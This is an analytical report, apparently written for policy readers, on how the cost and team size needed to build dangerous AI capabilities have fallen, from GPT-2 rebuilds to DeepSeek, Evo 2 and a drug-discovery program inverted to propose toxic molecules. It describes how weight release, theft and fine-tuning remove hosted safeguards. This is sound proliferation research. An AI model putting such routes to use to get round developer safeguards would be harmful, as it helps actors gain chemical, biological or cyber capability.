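# How the smallest group able to build a dangerous AI capability has changed over time

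## What "the smallest group" means and why it shrinks

If only a rich company can build an artificial intelligence (AI) capability at first, smaller companies can usually build it later, followed by university groups and sometimes a single person. For example, training an image-recognition program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost $1,112.60 in 2017 and $4.59 in 2021, according to the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*. The same task cost less because chips had become cheaper, cloud companies had cut their prices, and researchers had found training methods that needed less computation.

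A dangerous capability is one that gives serious help with cyberattacks, with biological or chemical weapons, or with building AI systems that can do these things. Some of this help already exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Fraud and faked images also do real harm, but we can learn little from them about how the smallest group shrinks, because in their case it can hardly shrink further. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), almost any motivated individual can now get first-rate tools for making such content.

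### People, money, compute and time

The minimum group for a capability is the smallest combination of people, money, compute and time that is enough to build it at a given date. Compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or sometimes in hours of chip time. Researchers hold the capability level fixed, such as at a benchmark score, because a 2017 price and a 2021 price are comparable only if they are for the same capability.

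RAND, an American research institute, describes attackers in much the same terms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts the groups that might try to steal an AI company's methods into five classes, taken from an earlier RAND report.

| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
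| Professional working opportunistically | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state-backed group | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

People, time and money never move in opposite directions in the RAND scheme, but they can when a group builds a model. In MLPerf, a competition to train a model to a set standard as fast as possible, the best time for image classification fell from 6.2 minutes in 2018 to 13.8 seconds in 2021. Over the same three years, the Stanford AI Index found, the average number of specialised chips in the top systems rose about sevenfold. Part of the winners' speed came from this extra hardware, so the time fell while the amount of equipment a group needed on hand rose.

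The money needed to reach a capability can also fall faster than the compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) looks at a contest with nearly the same ImageNet target, 92.9%, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the program's five best guesses. In less than a year, entrants cut the cost of reaching it from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold, so most of the saving must have come from other things that affect the price, which the paper lists as better chips, cheaper cloud computing and less idle hardware.

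The cost also depends on whether a group already knows how to build the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, which excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Only a group that already knows the method would face a cost closer to the smaller figure.

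### Building, obtaining and using

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections in a network loosely modelled on neurons. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on examples, and running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Most of the expense of training is in the first stage, pre-training, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

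Obtaining a model can cost almost nothing, because its weights are a file that can be copied. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and the developer can't take them back. Weights that are kept private may still be stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that stealing the weights has different results from stealing the training methods. A thief with the weights can run and adapt that one model immediately, while a thief who learns how it was trained can reuse that knowledge for later models, but only with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

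*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open release, points out that a group must combine an AI model with compute, data, people and working routines to use it effectively. The compute has become much cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 280-fold fall, between November 2022 and October 2024, in the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. There is no similar price series for the other requirements, and someone who downloads a model that can describe a laboratory procedure still needs a laboratory to carry it out.

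A group that wants a capability has four routes to it:

- Training from scratch needs the most compute and the most skill, and it leaves the group dependent on nobody else's model.
- Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It is cheap and works even when the teacher's weights are secret, but since it needs a teacher it cannot by itself push past the best existing model.
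- Fine-tuning open weights means taking a published model and training it a little further on chosen examples. The original developer has already paid for the expensive part.
- Renting access means sending requests to a model on the developer's own computers, for a fee. The developer can refuse a request, keep a log, or close the account.

That last kind of control no longer applies once a model is downloaded, because refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs belong to the hosted service and a copy on a private machine runs without them. Open release also has large benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists more competition among developers, access for poorer countries, and a say for more people in how AI develops. Once the file is published, the developer cannot limit these benefits to certain downloaders.

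### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of why the minimum falls and who gains when it does. Its model adapts earlier work on data by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe.

A developer spends a sum of money, *i*, on training compute. The price-performance of hardware, *f*ₕ, determines how many operations that money buys: *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, determines how much performance those operations produce: *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Pilz and colleagues call the combined function, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), compute efficiency. Both parts improve over time. A dollar buys more operations each year because hardware costs fall by about 30% annually, according to the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and each operation produces more performance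 as researchers find better methods.

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability takes 10²⁴ operations to train and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations. Training it costs $10 million. A few years later, a dollar buys twice as many operations and better algorithms need a quarter as many, so the cost falls to $1.25 million. Groups that could never have raised $10 million can now afford it. This fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance is the access effect. A company that still spends $10 million also gains, because it gets what would have cost $80 million before. This increase in the performance a fixed sum buys is the performance effect.

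Pilz and colleagues then follow an unnamed "Capability X", which appears once a model's performance passes some threshold, through three kinds of developer. A large investor reaches it first, a middling company reaches it after further improvements, and an individual reaches it later still. By then the large investor has moved further ahead. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for general readers, Heim and Pilz describe a case where X is dangerous and the large investor has reached an even more dangerous capability, Y, by the time the middling company reaches X. They call the time between when the large investor discovers X and when everyone else reaches it the critical period, during which a government that knows about X can prepare for its spread.

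The model is deliberately simple and includes only two of the four quantities in the minimum group, money and compute. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that large training runs are difficult to engineer, and that a group with plenty of chips but no experienced researchers may end up with a poor AI model. So the access effect shows when a group could afford a capability, which may be some time before it could build one.

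### Where the assumptions fail

In this model, Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer spends a constant amount, that all developers benefit equally from improvements, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. None of this is true, and they relax all three assumptions later in the paper.

AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of it made by the leading companies. That widens the leaders' advantage but does not stop the access effect, because a follower's cost of reaching last year's level depends on chip prices and known methods, not on how much the leader is spending to reach next year's.

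Secrecy does slow followers down. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. When a company keeps its methods secret, followers have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows them, or work them out independently. It is hard to say how long this delays them. The RAND study gives some reason to think the delay won't be very long for the simplest ideas. A few of the most valuable methods are simple enough to explain in a conversation, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even an amateur could exploit former employees or trick current ones. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal.

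The assumption that developers use only their own models is the least accurate. They can also distill other developers' models, rent access to them or steal them. When a developer publishes the weights of a leading model, the critical period for that model ends that day.

Big spenders tend to reach dangerous capabilities first with general-purpose models, where such capabilities usually come with scale, but not necessarily with specialised ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Pilz and colleagues warn that biological tools of this sort could matter for weapons.

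### Whether the leaders stay ahead

The performance effect keeps the largest spenders ahead only while performance can still improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has barely improved them since. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, the access effect continues and others catch up. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice-controlled device with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from a model that understands rarer words.

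Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think something similar will happen to language models in general, without any hard ceiling, because returns to compute diminish. They work with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls with compute *C* along a curve of the form *L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *L*₀. Here *L*₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and *A* and α are constants fitted to real training runs. They compare a developer that spends $1,000 every year with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 annually. Shared progress in chips and algorithms helps both. The gap in loss between them is

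*A* × (*C* of the small developer)^(−α) − *A* × (*C* of the large developer)^(−α)

and since each term shrinks towards zero, so must the gap. It widens at first, peaks after a little over three years on their main estimate of α, and then closes. An older estimate of α moves the peak out to about ten years. Their data on real models are thin. Among models in the same price range for users, the distance from the best did shrink, but the evidence on training was inconclusive. They are also unsure that the argument holds for models that learn from trial and error or from machine-made data, where the aim is no longer to predict a fixed body of human writing.

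A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without one, given reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute. Very few things people care about grow that slowly. The double logarithm arises because both developers' compute grows exponentially. The logarithms of their compute are straight lines over time with different slopes, which keep drawing apart, but the distance between the double logarithms settles at a constant.

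The answer therefore depends on the measure. Their example is two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the AI to finish the longest possible task alone, and will always prefer the expensive model.

Dangerous capabilities divide in the same way. Helping someone make a known toxin takes a fixed level of ability, and a cheap model that reaches that level can still help however far ahead the leading models are. When the task is breaking into a network whose owner runs a newer model, the owner's lead matters, though how much depends on whether attack or defence is easier in that field. The smallest group shrinks in both cases. Gundlach et al. and Pilz et al. disagree about how far ahead the richest developers will be when others reach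 a given capability, but in both models the others do reach it.

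## What notable models cost to build and to rebuild

GPT-2 is a well-documented example of a model that its developer thought too dangerous to publish in full and that others then rebuilt more and more cheaply. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (weights) to about 1.5 billion. At first the company published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It published the two middle sizes in May and August and the largest in November.

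The usual figure for the cost of the full model is $43,000. This is a reconstruction and not a disclosure by OpenAI. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, took the inputs from a 2019 Reddit thread and a model card, which is a short published description of a model:

32 TPU v3 chips × 168 hours × $8 per chip-hour = $43,008

TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and each rented for $8 an hour in 2019. An early outside estimate, quoted in a forum thread by sharemywin, *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, assumed 256 TPUs, which would have cost $2,048 an hour, or $344,000 for a full week. A correction later reduced the count to 32. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, supports the lower figure, citing a public estimate of about $50,000. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director when the company released the model.

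The GPT-2 paper has six authors. They had the support of a company's engineers and computers, so the work probably needed more than six people.

### The rebuilds of 2019

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 within about four months of the announcement. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) reports spending around 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never used TPUs or the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. Computing power, the expensive part, was free because a Google programme for researchers lent him a cluster of TPUs for about a week. The cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Leahy planned to publish the full model on 1 July unless someone gave him a good reason not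 to, but he kept it back after talking to other researchers. He had rebuilt GPT-2's design, but the notes to his published code warn that his model did not reach the full performance of the original.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of OpenAI's GPT-2. According to *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, neither had worked on language models before. They started from the code of Grover, a similar model by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected their own in the same way, by following links that Reddit users had voted up, extracting the text and removing duplicates. The finished model predicted unseen text about as well as the original on most test collections, as measured by perplexity.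 They valued the computing at about $50,000, and Google donated it.

In 2019, a rebuild still cost about as much as the original, but the smallest group able to do it had shrunk from a company's research team to two beginners. This was possible because the beginners had a published description, someone else's code and a sponsor, and they knew it could be done. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, demonstrating that a problem is solvable is usually harder than the engineering that follows.

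By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Clark, who was there at the time, thinks that withholding the model encouraged some of this work because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and suspects that a plain release would have led to fewer copies. This guess can't be tested, but the students at Brown did give the ease of replication as a reason for publishing.

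The training text that the Brown University graduate students created has outlasted their model. People downloaded the text about 1.2 million times in February 2023 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and data, according to Brown's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). By then, someone rebuilding GPT-2 could skip collecting the training text, one of the more tedious steps.

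### From $43,000 to $73

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, has rebuilt GPT-2 several times and published the code each time. In May 2024 he trained the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024). In July he trained the full-sized model in 24 hours for $672, on one rented machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. He warned that he had not fully tuned the code or comprehensively tested the result, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024).

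A month before the $672 run, Clark roughly estimated that it would cost $250, then doubled that to $500 to be safe, which was still too low. Clark's wider claim that GPT-2 had become more than a hundred times cheaper in five years was also a little premature, since the cost had fallen from $43,000 to $672, a factor of 64.

By October 2025 at the latest, a model slightly better than GPT-2 could be trained for $288 with nanochat, Karpathy's small program for training a chatbot from start to finish. Willison, in *nanochat*, gave the running cost as $24 an hour and the training time as 12 hours. On 29 January 2026, Karpathy cut the time to 3.04 hours, which lowered the cost to $73.

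Nanochat has a precise definition of matching GPT-2. A new model must beat the original's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combined measure over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. With the standard fixed, the saving is

$43,000 ÷ $73 ≈ 590

which Karpathy rounds to 600. Spread over seven years it is the seventh root of 590, or about 2.5 times cheaper each year. Most of it came from needing fewer chip-hours. OpenAI used 32 × 168 = 5,376 of them and Karpathy 8 × 3.04 ≈ 24, about 220 times fewer, while the price of a chip-hour fell only from $8 to $3. An H100 does far more work in an hour than a TPU v3 did, so these 220 times combine better chips with better methods. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and training text without giving each a share.

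The leaderboard has moved on since.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | Less precise, faster arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | More text in each training step |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | A different collection of training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
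| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | Further automated search |

RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated project summary produced in June, still lists 1.65 hours as the record. At $40, the cost has fallen nearly 1,100-fold since 2019. Renting spare machines, which the owner can take back at short notice, costs even less. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) puts a two-hour run on them at about $15.

The price fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year from 2019 to July 2024 and about 4 a year from then to January 2026, compared with 2.5 a year over the whole period. The tests differed, so the comparison is loose, but the fall likely sped up because people had begun to compete. Many of nanochat's improvements come from an older contest, modded-nanogpt, where entrants train the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can on one machine with eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates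 AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. The type of machine stayed the same, so nearly all of that gain must come from better software and methods. METR warns that what works at 124 million parameters may look very different at 100 billion.

The newest records also beat GPT-2's score by margins close to the random variation between runs. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy ran the March 3 recipe seven times, and three of the models missed GPT-2's score, though the average, 0.2571, just passed. At the listed price of $48 per run, the seven runs would have cost about $340, excluding evaluation, which isn't timed. Even in this hobby project, the price of the final run is a small part of the cost of confirming that the recipe works.

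One person set nanochat's January 2026 record, but he is among the most experienced people in the field and built on the work of dozens of others. Reproducing the result takes much less expertise, because the whole procedure is in a single published script that anyone who can rent a machine and type a command can run. The March 9 entry also reduces the need for expertise. An AI agent experimented by itself on a 12-layer model, and its improvements carried over to the full 24-layer model.

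### What became of the feared misuse

OpenAI looked for misuse during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found discussion of the model, mostly by people who understood little of the technology, which had died down by mid-May. They found no one writing code for a spam or phishing campaign. They could not see what governments and skilled criminal groups were doing in private, but they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

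Tests by OpenAI's outside partners showed that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. When OpenAI released the full model, it cited the small gap between the top two scores as a reason. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated groups could build such models without its help.

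Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of the gradual release but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. Clark, looking back in 2024, largely agrees. Every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly years later and with much better models, and it has mattered less than he expected. He thinks the most disruptive use so far has been cheap, low-quality text made to earn money online, which OpenAI had not listed. He also thinks the company pictured the wrong attacker. It asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, but few groups have OpenAI's skills, and large-scale abuse was not possible until there were products anyone could use.

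Clark concludes that "you cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade. This seems right for GPT-2, since a rule aimed at large spenders would not catch a $40 purchase. But the price fell this far only after the period in which control might have mattered. During the nine months of delay, a rebuild still cost about $50,000 and needed a sponsor. The case is also weak evidence on whether cheap rebuilding is dangerous, because GPT-2 was not very capable. Karpathy compares talking to his version to talking to a kindergartener. OpenAI was wrong about how capable a model must be to cause harm, but the price of rebuilding a model that is capable enough could fall in the same way.

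### GPT-3 and its rebuilds

GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it with about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and its paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, lists 31 authors. OpenAI did not publish the cost. The best-known estimate, $4.6 million, comes from the cloud company Lambda, which calculated that training would take 355 years on one V100 chip and multiplied that time by a rental price of $1.50 an hour.

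Two groups rebuilt GPT-3 at full size in 2022. Meta's OPT-175B has 19 authors and used 992 A100 chips, a generation newer than the V100. The paper describes at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures over two months, in which the team replaced more than 100 machines. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand volunteer researchers, trained the other model, BLOOM, for about three and a half months on 384 A100s in a French public supercomputer. BigScience valued the computing at $2 million to $5 million, a figure that unusually includes the preliminary experiments.

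A group smaller than BigScience's thousand volunteers could have trained BLOOM. Author lists overstate the minimum team size when a project accepts everyone and understate it when a company leaves out its infrastructure staff. They are still the only public figures for most models, and the 19 names on the OPT paper are probably closer to the minimum than BigScience's thousand.

The large saving came from training a smaller model on more text. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. That autumn, MosaicML, a company that sold training as a service, applied this finding and offered GPT-3's quality for about $450,000, by training a 30-billion-parameter model on 610 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This needed about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, a third as many as GPT-3, and newer chips made each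 operation cheaper. The estimated price therefore fell tenfold in a little over two years. MosaicML's figure was a projection, but in 2023 the company released a 30-billion-parameter model that did slightly better than GPT-3 in the company's own tests.

Karpathy estimated in 2024 that he could train a GPT-3 model on a hobbyist's budget of about $2,000, but he meant one of the smaller models in the family, with 350 million parameters. Headlines about rebuilding a famous model often refer to a smaller, less capable model with the same name.

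### GPT-4 and DeepSeek

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it stopped publishing even the size of the model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training had cost more than $100 million. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* compares that figure with Karpathy's. GPT-4's technical report credits about 280 people. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3.

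No one has rebuilt GPT-4 in the way that students rebuilt GPT-2, by following its description, because there is no description to follow. Other companies have reached its level with designs of their own. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek published with its weights in December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on most common tests, and its technical report itemises the cost:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

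DeepSeek trained V3 for just under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. The $2 is an assumed rent, since the company used its own cluster. Based on the model's size and the amount of text, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. One reason is that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

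The V3 report lists about 200 authors, not many fewer than the GPT-4 report, but V3 used about a sixth of the compute, and its stated cost was about one-eighteenth of GPT-4's. The cost comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what Altman included in his $100 million figure.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. At its release it was close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek later disclosed in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour. A group starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. But V3's weights have been public since 2024, and a group that downloads them would pay only the $294,000.

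### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek's report states that its $5.576 million figure covers only the official training run, but many news stories left out this qualification. Analysts think the company spent $500 million or more on hardware, about 90 times as much, though that hardware was also used for other models and for serving paying customers.

Experiments are probably the largest omitted cost at the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that less than half of this went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on trying out ideas, failed runs and unreleased models.

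These figures also leave out salaries. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full cost of developing four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of it. The share must have been higher for GPT-2, because six researchers cost much more than $43,000 over the months that such a project takes. Karpathy's $73 also leaves out the value of his time.

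Estimates of the cost of GPT-4's training run depend on how they account for the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million, counting electricity and only the share of the chips' working life that the run used. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. Stanford's AI Index, using rental prices, estimated $78 million. Which figure matters depends on the group. A start-up that can rent chips needs only the rental price, but a group that no cloud company will serve, perhaps because it is under sanctions or wants to stay hidden, has to acquire the chips.

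How much of the omitted cost a follower bears depends on how much of the research has been published. Someone running nanochat's script bears almost none of it, because Karpathy and the contest entrants have already done the experiments and published the results. A company rebuilding GPT-4 without a description had to repeat much of the research. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so a competent team that wanted another V3 would likely spend more than $5.6 million but less than DeepSeek's actual total.

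### The rising cost of the largest runs

New models became more expensive to build while old ones became cheaper to rebuild. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs, counting chips and energy, had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027. Extending their $40 million figure for GPT-4 at that rate for three years gives about $550 million for 2026. This fits with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which puts the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

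The price of a frontier run has, by coincidence, been rising about as fast as the price of rebuilding GPT-2 has been falling. A government can use frontier prices to estimate how many companies can afford to lead, a number that is small and may be shrinking. Those prices don't show how many can afford last year's capability. If the price of V3's final run fell 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's has, it would reach $1,000 in about 2034. This is only an illustration, because one rented machine can now train GPT-2, while V3 needed two thousand chips working together, and cheaper chips alone don't remove that engineering problem. Statistical estimates across many models give a better idea of the rate than any single series.

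In the table, "estimate" marks figures that someone other than the developer calculated, or that the developer derived from an assumed rental price.

| Model | Year | People | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 2019 | 6 authors | 32 TPU v3 for 168 hours | $43,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-2, Leahy | 2019 | 1 undergraduate | Google TPU cluster for about a week | €600–800, plus donated computing |
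| GPT-2, Gokaslan and Cohen | 2019 | 2 master's students, 4 authors | Not stated | $50,000 (estimate), donated |
| GPT-3, original | 2020 | 31 authors | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | $4.6 million (estimate) |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 19 authors | 992 A100s over two months | Not stated |
| BLOOM | 2022 | Over 1,000 volunteers | 384 A100s for three and a half months | $2–5 million (estimate), with preliminary experiments |
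| GPT-3 quality, MosaicML | 2022 | Not stated | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | $450,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 280 credited | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate) | Over $100 million, stated by Altman |
| GPT-2, Karpathy | 2024 | 1, using public tools | 8 H100s for 24 hours | $672 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | About 200 authors | 2.788 million H800-hours | $5.576 million (estimate), final run only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | About 200 authors | 147,000 H800-hours | $294,000 (estimate), on top of V3 |
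| GPT-2 level, nanochat | January 2026 | 1, using others' published methods | 8 H100s for 3.04 hours | $73 |
| GPT-2 level, nanochat | March 2026 | A few contributors and an AI agent | 8 H100s for 1.65 hours | $40 (estimate) |

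## Specialised chemical and biological models built by small teams

The largest spenders generally reach a capability first, as they did with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues noted that models trained only on molecules, proteins or DNA can be an exception, because a program that does one narrow task may need little compute. In chemistry, two scientists have already shown that an ordinary computer can be enough.

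### A drug-discovery program run in reverse

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, to give a talk on how people might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them, normally penalising predicted toxicity. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead.

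In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the threshold. They included known chemical weapons, which surprised the company because the program's training data did not contain them, and new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. The paper mentions an "in-house server", while Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes the machine as a 2015 Mac.

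Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins decided not to narrow the list down by computer because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They left technical details out of the paper, and the editor and reviewers then cut more, according to Ekins's later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

The six hours were only the time needed to run the program. The company had already built the generator and the toxicity models, much as DeepSeek already had V3 when it spent $294,000 on R1. A group starting from scratch would need longer, but probably not much money, because the training molecules came from a public database and the generator resembles open-source software. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, points out that the company showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not whether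 the new molecules are toxic.

### Training compute from AlphaFold to Evo 2

Training the first version of AlphaFold would have cost around $1,500 at the price per operation implied by the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3, an amount almost any university department could have paid. AlphaFold was still not a small group's work, because DeepMind, one of the richest AI laboratories, built it and trained it on protein structures that other scientists had spent decades working out and publishing.

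Evo 2, a model of DNA released in February 2025, was expensive even by the standards of language models. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) from more than 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and here a token is one nucleotide:

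6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is seven times as many as GPT-3 and about two-thirds as many as DeepSeek-V3. Drug Discovery News' *AI model trained on 100,000 species* reports that the work used more than 2,000 H100s for several months. Three months on 2,000 chips, at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, would cost about $9 million. Nvidia was a partner in the project, along with scientists from Stanford, two campuses of the University of California, the University of Washington and the AI company Goodfire. The team published the weights, the training code and the data (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

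Much smaller teams still train useful models from scratch. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of protein models that follow the design of ESM-2, an earlier open model. Twelve researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere trained them on a British public supercomputer. The largest has 3 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, training it took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, which would cost roughly $19,000 at the chip price and efficiency the researchers assume. They chose not to release the models' weights.

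| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, first version | 2020 | 10²⁰ | 1/3,000 | DeepMind |
| Largest model of Maiwald and colleagues | 2026 | 5.7 × 10²¹ (calculated) | 1/55 | 12 authors, public supercomputer |
| Evo 1 | 2024 | 1.3 × 10²² (calculated) | 1/25 | Arc Institute and Stanford |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 | OpenAI, 31 authors |
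| Evo 2, larger version | 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ (calculated) | 7 | Arc Institute, Nvidia and universities |

Data may matter more than compute in biology. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted in 2026 that companies are increasingly building biological models on private datasets. If the best data stay private, a few rich organisations could still end up with the strongest tools, and outsiders would know less about what those tools can do.

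### Phage genomes designed with Evo

In 2025 eight researchers, most of them at Stanford and the Arc Institute, reported the first working genomes that an AI model had designed from end to end. The final version of their paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in August 2026. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. The team chose a well-studied phage with only 11 genes as a template and a harmless strain of *E. coli* as the host.

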